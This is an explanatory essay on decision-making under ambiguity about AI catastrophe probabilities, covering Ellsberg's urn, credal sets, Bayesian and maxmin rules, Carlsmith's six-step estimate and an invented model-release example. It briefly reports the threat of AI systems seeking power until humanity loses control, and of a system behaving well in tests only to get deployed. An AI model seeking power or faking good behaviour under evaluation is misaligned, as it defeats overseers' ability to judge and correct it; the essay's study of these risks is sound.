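# Representing Ambiguity About the Probabilities of AI Outcomes in Decision-Making

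## Risk, ambiguity and outcomes not yet imagined

Most theories of rational choice start from a person who knows what might happen and how likely each possibility is. People who make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence seldom know both. A company may be able to list the ways a new system could do harm and still have no good basis for saying whether the worst of them has a chance of one in a thousand or one in twenty. Forecasters are little help, since their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ widely. Decision theorists call this uncertainty about probabilities ambiguity, and they disagree about how a reasonable person should act under it. The disagreement goes back to economists of the 1920s and 1930s, and it took its present form from a puzzle about an urn of coloured balls in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961).

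### Degrees of belief and expected value

Probability here means degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something. She assigns 0 to what she rules out and 1 to what she is sure of. The numbers must be consistent, so if two events cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other occurs must equal the sum of their probabilities. Under this definition, a one-off event can have a probability, such as the theft of a particular model from a particular laboratory next year, even though nobody can rerun the year and count the thefts.

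An observer cannot see a person's degree of belief directly, so theorists have tried to infer it from behavior. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey linked a probability of 1/3 to the kind of belief that would lead someone to bet at 2 to 1. The American statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory on this idea in 1954. He showed that if a person's choices among bets obey a short list of axioms, an observer can infer the person's probabilities from those choices.

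Expected value combines degrees of belief with what is at stake: multiply the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a firm uses a language model to read invoices. It gains $2 for every invoice the model reads correctly and loses $50 for every one it misreads, and a million past invoices have shown that the model misreads 1 in 100. The expected value per invoice is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 50, or $1.48. Expected utility is the same sum with utility in place of money, utility being a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. (A loss that bankrupts the firm may matter far more than ten times as much as a loss one tenth the size.) In symbols, the expected utility of an option *f* is

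EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over every state of the world *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of that state, and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the utility of what the option yields in it.

Brian Hill's survey *Decision under Uncertainty* (2018) divides the orthodox view, Bayesianism, into a thesis about belief and a thesis about decision. The first is that a single probability function can represent what a rational person believes. The second is that a rational person takes whichever action has the highest expected utility given those beliefs. Doubts about the belief thesis begin with its precision. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of one's degree of belief that the average surface temperature of the Earth will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If it is 0.75, why not 0.75001? The firm can use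 its records to answer that sort of question about the invoices, but it is hard to see what anyone could use to answer it about the climate in 2080.

### Known odds, unknown odds and missing outcomes

The invoice firm faces *risk*, which means it can list the possible outcomes and knows their probabilities. The model will either read the next invoice correctly or make an error, and the chance of an error is 1%.

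A decision-maker faces *ambiguity* when they can list the possible outcomes but know their probabilities only partly or not at all. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) gives AI catastrophe, including human extinction, as a possible case. The outcome is easy to describe, but some people think no one can say how probable it is. Sunstein suggests that people may be unable to assign a probability to an event if it is new or unrepeatable, if it depends on how the parts of a complicated system interact, or if the relevant factors are too many and too hard to identify in advance. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would plausibly meet all of these conditions.

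Ambiguity comes in degrees. Someone may know only that a probability lies between 10% and 20%, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. If the bounds are 1.99% and 2%, the case is risk for all practical purposes, but if they are 1% and 99%, the chooser knows almost nothing about the probability.

*Unawareness* means not having thought of some of the outcomes that could occur. For example, before releasing a new model, a team might list fraud, malicious software and bad medical advice as its possible harms. The harm that occurs might instead come from thousands of copies of the model bidding against one another in an electricity market, which nobody on the team had imagined. Because the team never thought of this outcome, it could not assign it a probability or even a range, which is different from assigning it too low a probability. People can't give current examples of their own unawareness,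 because thinking of an outcome makes them aware of it, so examples have to be hypothetical or come from hindsight.

"Uncertainty" is the broad term for all of these conditions, but usage varies. Many economists use it only for ambiguity, or call ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty", and Sunstein calls unawareness "ignorance". He observes that over time research can turn unawareness into ambiguity and ambiguity into risk. This is one reason to delay a decision, although waiting also has drawbacks.

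### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) proposed reserving the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He wanted to explain profit. A business that knows how often its warehouses burn down can insure them and treat the premium as a regular cost, so such hazards cannot explain why some businesses make profits and others losses. Knight's explanation was judgement about situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. He also recognised something close to unawareness, and listed separately events too revolutionary, and too unexpected by anyone, to count as errors of judgement.

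Unmeasurable uncertainty is named after Knight, but Knight thought the distinction between it and measurable risk made little difference to a person facing a single case. Such a person, Knight wrote, expresses her opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, then feels about it as she would about any other probability. For Knight, measurable risk was valuable because many cases could be grouped so that the losses averaged out. Knight added that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as wholly isolated, except perhaps when their whole fortune or their life depends on it. A decision that could end in an AI catastrophe is such a case. Read strictly, Knight's argument therefore doesn't support a special rule for people facing that decision.

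John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, as are the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention will become obsolete. About these matters, Keynes wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had properly calculated the advantages, each multiplied by its probability.

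Both economists were therefore open to the objection that, if people act as though they have probabilities even when they say they have none, the distinction might describe only a feeling. Savage's theory strengthened this objection, because it gave observers a way to infer a probability from anyone's bets, provided the bets were orderly, even if that person claimed not to have one.

### Ellsberg's urn

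Ellsberg looked for bets on which reasonable people would violate Savage's axioms. One example uses two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first urn holds the two colours in an undisclosed proportion, and the second holds exactly 50 of each. Most people preferred to draw from the second urn whether they were asked to bet on red or on black. Beliefs about probability cannot explain both preferences, because red and black cannot both be less likely in the first urn than in the second when the two probabilities in each urn must add up to 1. Ellsberg later found that Knight had imagined nearly the same comparison but had predicted the opposite, that a person who did not know the proportion would, if forced to bet, have to treat the two colours as equally likely.

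The better-known example uses only one urn, which contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. (Ellsberg used black instead of blue; later writers often change the colours.) Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets on the result.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Blue (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
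| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Subjects choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. Ellsberg reported that they very frequently prefer both I to II and IV to III.

Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities that a person gives to red, blue and yellow. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so a person who maximises expected utility will rank the bets by their chance of winning, however much she values $100 or dislikes gambling. If she prefers I to II, then *r* > *b*. If she prefers IV to III, then *r* + *y* < *b* + *y*. Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *r* < *b*, which contradicts the first inequality. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, so a wrong guess about the blue balls cannot explain her preferences.

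Savage's axioms rule out this pattern through the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share in some event should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and Bets III and IV are the same two bets with $100 added on yellow. A person who obeys the principle and prefers I to II must therefore prefer III to IV. But the principle does not account for how the extra $100 changes what she knows about her chance of winning. Adding yellow to the bet on blue removes the ambiguity, because exactly 60 balls now win, while adding it to the bet on red creates ambiguity.

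Preferring bets with known probabilities to comparable bets with unknown ones is called *ambiguity aversion*. Some people have the opposite preferences, II over I and III over IV, and no single probability function fits their choices either. Ellsberg explained both patterns by suggesting that people consider the quality of their information as well as the payoffs and likelihoods. Quality here means how much information there is, how reliable it is, and whether it all points the same way. On this account, ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence or the experts conflict. Ellsberg expected to find ambiguity in the results of research and development, among other situations. He thought that people in such situations often act conservatively, as if the bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates imply, though they don't really expect the worst.

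Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues rather than running a controlled experiment. He told them when their answers broke the axioms and let them think again. Some, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them and still wanted to after reflection, including Savage, at least the last time Ellsberg asked. This method suits the question of what thoughtful people endorse, but it cannot show how common the preference for known probabilities is. Later experiments found the preference in many subjects, though not all, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy some suggest that it is rarer than people usually suppose. The preference can also reverse. Hill notes that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

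The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a more deflationary reading. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet usually has some advantage, and a person who is just as suspicious in the laboratory may avoid any urn whose contents the experimenter could have rigged. Her choices would then fit an ordinary probability model of a game against an opponent. This may well explain part of the behaviour. It explains less well why some people kept their preferences even after they understood the set-up and saw the conflict with the axioms, and it doesn't settle whether they were right to do so.

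### Credal sets

If no single probability function fits what a person knows about the urn, a natural alternative is to use several at once. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the whole committee represents the agent. Orthodox Bayesian belief is the special case of a committee with one member. When the agent learns something, each member revises its opinion by conditional probability, and any member that had given the evidence a probability of zero drops out.

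For the urn, the set contains every distribution of the form (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) over red, blue and yellow, with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The distribution with λ = 0 corresponds to an urn with no blue balls, λ = 2/3 to one with no yellow balls, and λ = 1/3 to an even split of the 60 balls. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. (For some infinite sets, these are limits that no member reaches.) Red has a lower and an upper probability of 1/3. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The upper probability of an event always equals 1 minus the lower probability that it does not occur. For example, "not blue" has a lower probability of 1/3, so blue has an upper probability of 2/3.

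Lower and upper probabilities omit some of the information in the set of distributions. The ranges for blue and yellow alone don't rule out an urn with neither colour, but every distribution in the set does, because the probabilities of blue and yellow always add up to 2/3. The lower probability of "blue or yellow" is therefore 2/3, even though the lower probability of each colour is 0. This is why the definition refers to a set of whole distributions rather than a range for each event.

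A credal set also differs from a precise probability that a person holds but cannot report exactly. If a person had a definite probability for blue but could only report it as "between 0 and 2/3", her rational choices would still fit one member of the set, whereas the Ellsberg choices fit none. Taking the Ellsberg choices to be rational therefore means accepting that the beliefs of someone who makes them don't assign blue a single probability. It also means giving up the usual rule of maximising expected utility, because an option can have different expected utilities under different members of the set. Several decision rules exist for credal sets, and they can lead people with the same beliefs and values to different choices.

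### A release decision

A small invented example lets us compare them. A developer has finished training a powerful AI system and can release it now, release it with safeguards, or delay. The outcomes that matter are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and payoffs are in arbitrary units of utility.

| Option | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −1000 |
| Release with safeguards | +8 | −200 |
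| Delay | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are made up. They assume that safeguards slightly reduce usefulness and limit the damage of a catastrophe but do not make one less likely. The same probability *p* therefore applies to both kinds of release. They also assume that delay causes no loss and prevents the catastrophe altogether, which ignores the possibility that a competitor releases something similar in the meantime. The example leaves out unawareness, since an outcome that nobody had thought of would have no column in the table.

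The developer's evidence shows only that *p* lies between 0.1% and 5%. Its credal set contains one distribution for each value of *p* in that range.

For any given *p*, the expected values follow from the definition:

- Release now: 10(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 10 − 1010*p*
- Release with safeguards: 8(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 8 − 208*p*
- Delay: 0

Releasing now and releasing with safeguards are equally good when 10 − 1010*p* = 8 − 208*p*, which simplifies to 802*p* = 2, so *p* is about 0.25%. Releasing with safeguards and delaying are equally good when 8 − 208*p* = 0, so *p* is about 3.85%. Releasing now becomes worse than delaying when *p* is above about 0.99%, but this does not affect which option is best, because releasing with safeguards is better than both at that point.

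| Probability of catastrophe | Release now | Release with safeguards | Delay | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 7.79 | 0 | Release now |
| 1% | −0.10 | 5.92 | 0 | Release with safeguards |
| 3% | −20.30 | 1.76 | 0 | Release with safeguards |
| 5% | −40.50 | −2.40 | 0 | Delay |

Ambiguity makes this choice difficult because the developer's range for *p*, 0.1% to 5%, contains both switching points, so each of the three options is best for some value of *p* that the developer cannot exclude. If the evidence had put *p* between 0.3% and 3%, release with safeguards would have had the highest expected value throughout that range, and the developer could have chosen it without a more precise estimate. Sunstein makes the same point about regulation. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt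 it without assigning probabilities to the values within that range.

Safeguards are the best option if *p* is between 0.25% and 3.85%, which is most of the range from 0.1% to 5%. Counting this in their favour assumes that every value in the range is equally likely, and the developer has no more information about that than about *p* itself.

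## The case for using a single probability

A precise Bayesian would tell the developer to choose one value of *p*, however thin the evidence, and then take the option with the highest expected value. Precise Bayesians accept that some probabilities rest on far better evidence than others, but they deny that this difference calls for a separate decision rule.

### How preferences yield a probability

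Savage's axioms apply to preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. A person who satisfies them can rank any two acts, and if she prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, she also prefers *f* to *h*. She obeys the sure-thing principle. How much she likes an outcome does not depend on the state in which she receives it. If she would rather have $100 on event A than $100 on event B, she would make the same choice with a prize of $5, so an observer can interpret her choice as a judgement that A is more likely. She can also divide the world into events as unlikely as she pleases, for instance by imagining a long series of coin tosses, which gives her a fine scale for comparing the likelihood of any event. Savage proved that such a person chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and that only one probability function fits her choices. An observer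 can therefore derive her utilities and probabilities together without knowing either in advance, which Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe as a joint formalisation.

In practice, we can use an urn of 100 balls instead of coin tosses to measure someone's probability that a thief will steal a particular AI model next year. She chooses between receiving $100 if the theft happens and receiving $100 if she draws a red ball. If she prefers to bet on the theft when three balls are red, but on drawing a red ball when four are, her probability of the theft is between 3% and 4%.

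Precise Bayesians add that nobody can avoid choosing by declining to name a probability. If the developer delays, it acts as though *p* were above 3.85%. If it releases with safeguards, it acts as though *p* were between 0.25% and 3.85%, and if it releases now, as though *p* were below 0.25%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) similarly says that people who care about the future and try to influence it will often be betting on it, whether or not they make explicit forecasts.

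This point is weaker on its own than it looks. A single choice is consistent with a range of probabilities, and a developer who followed a different rule would also have to pick one of the three options. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices reveals odds with each bet she accepts, but no single probability function matches all of those odds. To conclude that she ought to have one, we need to accept Savage's axioms, above all the sure-thing principle, as requirements of rationality. Defenders of the axioms mostly point to what can happen to people who violate them. The philosopher Adam Elga, for example, has argued that a person with a range of probabilities may turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit.

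### Thin evidence and resilience

Someone who uses single probabilities can still treat a well-supported probability differently from a guess, because new evidence usually changes the guess more. This answers a common complaint that one number cannot distinguish the two. In Ellsberg's example, two urns each hold 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 red balls and the other has an unknown number. A person with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 50% in both. Suppose she then draws one ball from each urn, sees that both are red, and puts them back. Her probability that the next ball from the known urn will be red is still 50%. If she initially considered every number of red balls from 0 to 100 equally likely, her probability for the other urn rises to 67%.

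The two probabilities began equal but differed in *resilience*, which is how little a probability moves as new evidence comes in. On the precise view, thin evidence is reflected in low resilience. The developer can report that its probability of catastrophe is about 2.5%, and that it would not be surprised if a month of testing moved the figure below 0.5% or above 4%. Rounding the estimate to "low", or replacing it with a range, would discard the developer's best guess without telling anyone how firmly it holds that guess. A statement about resilience also corrects the impression, which a decimal place can give, that a forecaster is more expert than she is.

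### When uncertainty about a probability averages out

A person who is unsure which value of *p* is right can assign probabilities to the values themselves. These are *second-order probabilities*. If she gives weight *w*ᵢ to each possible value *p*ᵢ, her overall probability of catastrophe is the weighted average

*p̄* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

An option that pays *a* if there is no catastrophe and *b* if there is one has an expected value of *a*(1 − *p*) + *bp*, which is linear in *p*. Averaging it over all the *p*ᵢ therefore gives *a*(1 − *p̄*) + *bp̄*, the same value as if she were certain of *p̄*. So for a one-off choice with fixed payoffs, the spread of the *p*ᵢ around *p̄* doesn't affect the expected value.

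If the developer gives equal weight to 0.1% and 5%, its mean probability is 2.55%. It might instead spread its weight log-uniformly over the range, so that intervals with the same ratio between their endpoints get equal weight. The interval from 0.1% to 0.2% then counts as much as the interval from 2% to 4%, and the mean is (5% − 0.1%) / ln 50, or about 1.25%.

| Second-order distribution | Mean | Release now | Release with safeguards | Delay |
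|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on 0.1% and 5% | 2.55% | −15.76 | 2.70 | 0 |
| Log-uniform from 0.1% to 5% | 1.25% | −2.65 | 5.39 | 0 |

Both distributions favour release with safeguards. The developer can have serious doubts about which is better and still know what to do.

The restriction to one-off choices matters. Suppose the developer made ten releases that shared the same *p*. If it was certain that *p* was 2.55%, it would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 22.8%. If it instead gave equal weight to 0.1% and 5%, it would put that chance at 20.6%, because it would see a 50% chance that all ten releases were nearly safe.

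The spread also determines how much further evidence is worth. Suppose a study would reveal the true value of *p* to the developer with equal weight on 0.1% and 5%. Half the time the developer would learn that *p* is 0.1% and release now, with an expected value of 8.99. Otherwise it would learn that *p* is 5% and delay, for a value of 0. The average is 4.50, compared with 2.70 without the study, so the study is worth 1.80 units of utility. Under the log-uniform distribution it is worth only 0.24 units, because 70% of the weight lies on values of *p* for which safeguards are the best option anyway. It would be worth nothing to a developer certain that *p* was 2.55%. A precise Bayesian can therefore recommend research before a risky decision, and recommend it more strongly when probabilities are uncertain, without any aversion to ambiguity.

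### Multiplying uncertain steps

Uncertainty about probabilities is harder to handle in models that multiply several of them. The best-known example in the debate about AI is in Carlsmith's report, which divides one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which humans lose control of power-seeking AI systems, into six premises. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

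| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
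| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported in April 2021 as about 5%. Treating the first premise as now certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged gives 7.9%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

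Carlsmith also listed reasons to distrust the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the premises as less closely connected than they are. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each additional premise tends to lower the product. Because this kind of catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, the product is a lower bound. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was by then used to thinking in terms of six.

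Carlsmith multiplied single numbers. If each number is itself uncertain, the product is uncertain too, and its median can be far below its mean. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%, independently of the other. The four equally likely combinations give products of 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 25%, so the median is 0.5% but the mean is 6.5%. Products of uncertain probabilities tend to be skewed in this way because one very low factor makes the whole product tiny, and a high factor elsewhere cannot make up for it, since no probability is higher than 100%.

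One analyst applied this idea to Carlsmith's chain, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had devised to estimate whether humanity is alone in the universe. The analyst asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for a probability at each step, assuming that advanced AI arrives and dropping the 2070 deadline. A program then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%. The analyst preferred the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not), which came to 1.6%, and concluded that most people concerned about AI had overestimated the risk.

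For a decision with fixed payoffs, the arithmetic mean is the right probability to use. If the 5,000 products represent equally credible values of the risk, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean under the rules of probability. A critic pointed out that 7.6% of the products were above 35%. Those cases alone add at least 2.66 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. The geometric mean may be a sensible way to pool several forecasters' opinions, but choosing an action after pooling them into a distribution is a separate task.

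In the release decision, using the median can lead to the opposite choice from using the mean. If the developer's uncertainty about *p* matched the two-step example, the median of 0.5% would favour release with safeguards, with an expected value of 6.96. At the mean of 6.5%, the expected value of that option is −5.53, so the developer should delay. The median does not reflect how high *p* is in the worst quarter of cases, where it is 25%, and those cases account for nearly all of the expected loss. The lopsided shape of the distribution is still useful for deciding what to investigate, as the analyst also argued. Learning the true value of *p* would be worth 5.95 units, and learning the probability of only one of the two steps would be worth 3.73.

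Critics also objected to drawing each step's answer from a different person. Someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the rest, probably because of a general view about how controllable AI will be. When the analyst multiplied each person's own answers together instead, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3% rather than 9.65%, although gaps in the survey data explain a little of the difference. In the two-step example, the mean rises from 6.5% to 12.5% if the steps either both have a probability of 1% or both have a probability of 50%. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, in models where several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster, the relationships between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first seems for someone with no reason to favour any outcome. A precise Bayesian can accept this, since correlation is a feature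 of a probability distribution and calls for a better model rather than a new decision rule. But a modeller who gets the correlations wrong can be out by a factor of two or more, even if every individual step is right.

### Ellsberg's choices as mistakes

Precise Bayesians still need to explain why so many people prefer known odds. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) attribute the preference to the suspicion of rigged bets described earlier, a habit that is useful when buying a used car but misplaced when the urn isn't rigged.

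Al-Najjar and Weinstein also ask what it would mean for a person's probability to be wrong. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory, held that there are no true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find more useful the mathematician Émile Borel's suggestion that the true probability of an event is the one on which the best-informed people would agree. On that account, worrying about not knowing the true probability makes sense when someone better informed may act against you. A regulator who must rely on a developer's own safety estimate is plausibly in this position. The developer might be too, if its system behaved well in tests only in order to be deployed, a possibility Carlsmith discusses. Where there is no better-informed opponent, Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard aversion to ambiguity as an error.

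As evidence that ambiguity aversion is a mistake, Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy. About 80% of Halevy's subjects were ambiguity averse. He also tested whether they valued a compound lottery, in which the prizes are tickets for further lotteries, the same as the simple lottery obtained by multiplying the chances. This is the same reduction that turns second-order probabilities into a mean. Of the subjects who valued the two lotteries equally, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that ambiguity aversion goes with poor probabilistic reasoning. The figures also fit a less critical explanation, that some people dislike being unsure of their chances, whether or not the lottery's probabilities are known.

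If suspicion produces Ellsberg's choices, experimenters who remove it should see fewer of them. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, went to some trouble to remove it. They used decks of cards instead of urns, counted out a practice deck in front of the subjects, and let them watch a machine shuffle it. Each deck had a known share of red cards, and the rest were black or white in unknown proportions. By changing the share of red cards from question to question, the researchers estimated two points of indifference for each subject:

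- *r*₁, the share of red at which she was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black
- *r*₂, the share of red at which she was indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white"

The sure-thing principle requires *r*₁ and *r*₂ to be equal. If a subject also considers black and white equally likely, both are 1/3. For an ambiguity-averse subject, *r*₁ is lower than *r*₂, because she will accept a smaller chance of winning if she knows what that chance is. If she always expected the least favourable deck, *r*₁ would be 0 and *r*₂ would be 1/2.

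About a third of the laboratory subjects' results fell in the small region around 1/3 for both numbers, compared with about 6% expected from random answers. The assumption that subjects expect the least favourable deck predicted their choices very badly. In the best-fitting statistical model, subjects treated black and white as about equally likely and sometimes strayed from that, slightly more often towards ambiguity aversion than away from it. The researchers' test rejected a version with no ambiguity aversion at the 10% significance level but not at the 5% level, so the evidence for even this modest tendency is not strong.

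Much of the apparent difference between these low figures and the 60–70% that other researchers commonly report arose because Binmore and colleagues required a subject to show the aversion in two related comparisons. Judged on *r*₁ alone, between 53% and 73% of the results would have counted as strongly ambiguity averse, depending on the version of the experiment. Many people who avoid unknown odds in one comparison don't do so consistently, but the careful procedure, which removed grounds for suspicion, did not make the single-comparison pattern disappear.

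Later work by some of the same researchers supports the point about consistency. In *Ambiguity Attitudes, Framing, and Consistency*, Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues classed 28% of their subjects as highly inconsistent and about as many as highly consistent. Ambiguity seeking was much more frequent among the inconsistent subjects, so some of it may be noise. The researchers also found that attitudes to ambiguity changed very little when bets were framed as losses rather than gains, although some earlier experimenters had found that people facing losses prefer unknown odds. This comparison is relevant to decisions about catastrophe, where the stakes are mostly losses.

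None of these experiments can settle whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a comparison from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who imagined asking people for the sum of 2 and 2, getting an average answer of 4.31, and announcing that as the result. Lindley wrote that it would be better to teach them arithmetic. But people seldom defend a mistake in adding 2 and 2 once someone has shown it to them, whereas several accomplished theorists among Ellsberg's colleagues kept their choices after he explained the axioms.

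### Are precise numbers arbitrary?

Nothing in the developer's evidence favors 2.55% over 2.56%. A precise Bayesian can reply that the difference has no practical effect, since every value between 0.25% and 3.85% leads to the same choice. Replacing the number with a range would still be arbitrary, because the developer would have to say why the range ends at 5% and not at 5.1%, and for some decision rules the endpoint matters a great deal. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his own figures very lightly, and offers them because phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder to find out where people disagree.

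Some critics accept precise probabilities for private decisions but not as grounds for public policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It gives the example of a limit on the open release of AI models, which would burden people who may have good reason to doubt the forecasts behind it. The essay does not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. Savage's axioms do not address this argument, because they describe one person's preferences and the argument is about what a government owes the people it governs.

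The objection from arbitrariness is more serious when reasonable probabilities lead to different choices. If the developer divides its weight between 0.1% and 5%, it should release now if it puts less than about 3% of the weight on the higher figure, delay if it puts more than about 76% there, and release with safeguards in between. Equal weighting does not settle the choice, because a person can spread weight evenly over the values of *p* or over their logarithms, and the means differ by a factor of two. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that Bayesian methods do not tell people what makes beliefs reasonable or how to form them. The axioms require the developer to assign a weight to the higher figure and use it consistently, but 60% or 90% would satisfy them equally well.

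## Guarding against the worst probability in a set

A developer that cannot justify any particular weights can leave them out and work with the range alone. Under the *maxmin rule*, it finds the expected value of each option under every distribution in its credal set, notes the lowest figure for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule the kind of foundation that Savage had given expected utility. They value an option *f* at

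*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *C* is the credal set. This value is the option's *lower expectation*. If *C* has only one member, there is nothing to minimise over and the formula reduces to expected utility. The statistician Abraham Wald had already recommended in 1950 that experimenters guard against the worst case when they do not know the prior distribution, and Gilboa and Schmeidler pointed out that their axioms support his criterion.

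The rule yields Ellsberg's choices. If the $100 prize has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, the lower expectation of each bet is its lowest chance of winning.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Number of blue balls that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | any |
| II: blue | 0 | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | 1/3 | 60 |
| IV: blue or yellow | 2/3 | any |

Bet I therefore beats Bet II, and Bet IV beats Bet III. Bets II and III do worst with different mixes of balls, which is why no single distribution could produce both preferences. Someone who is sure that the urn holds between 25 and 35 blue balls makes the same choices, so the range need not be as wide as 0 to 60. Binmore and colleagues found that assuming the least favourable deck possible gave poor predictions, but this does not count against a narrower set.

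### What replaces the independence axiom

Gilboa and Schmeidler work with options whose outcomes can be lotteries with known chances. This lets a person mix two options, for example by tossing a coin to decide which one she gets. The *independence axiom* is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle in this setting. Under this axiom, if she prefers *f* to *g*, she must also prefer a mixture of *f* and *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*, whatever *h* is.

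Someone who dislikes ambiguity has reason to reject the independence axiom. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, and she is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If she tosses a fair coin to choose her colour before drawing a ball, she has a 50% chance of winning whichever ball she draws, so she has replaced an unknown chance with a known one. But independence implies that the coin gives her no advantage. Because she values the two bets equally, mixing them must be as good as mixing the bet on black with itself, which is just the bet on black.

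Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker axioms:

- *Certainty independence*: the independence condition holds whenever *h* is a constant option, one that gives the same result in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if a person is indifferent between *f* and *g*, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

A constant option cannot offset the ambiguity in another option, so mixing with it gives her no reason to change her ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary option, and are therefore less likely to reverse their preferences. The second axiom allows for hedging, as with the coin. The other axioms are standard: she can rank every pair of options, her ranking is transitive, small changes in the chances do not make it jump, and she never prefers an option that is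 worse in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies all of these axioms if and only if some utility function and some credal set make her choices fit the maxmin formula. Unless she is indifferent between everything, only one closed and convex set will do. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.)

Certainty independence is a more questionable assumption than it looks when the stakes are extreme. Hill relates it to Savage's condition that the size of the prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on. If every utility in a problem is multiplied by a thousand, a maxmin chooser ranks the options as before. So a developer that wants to be more averse to ambiguity about extinction than about a lost contract cannot use the same credal set for both.

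### Three rules for the release decision

In the release decision, both kinds of release do worst when *p* is 5% and best when it is 0.1%. The table shows these extremes and each option's largest *regret*. Regret here is the gap between an option's expected value and the highest expected value among the three options at the same *p*.

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Largest regret |
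|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −40.50 | 8.99 | 40.50 |
| Release with safeguards | −2.40 | 7.79 | 2.40 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 8.99 |

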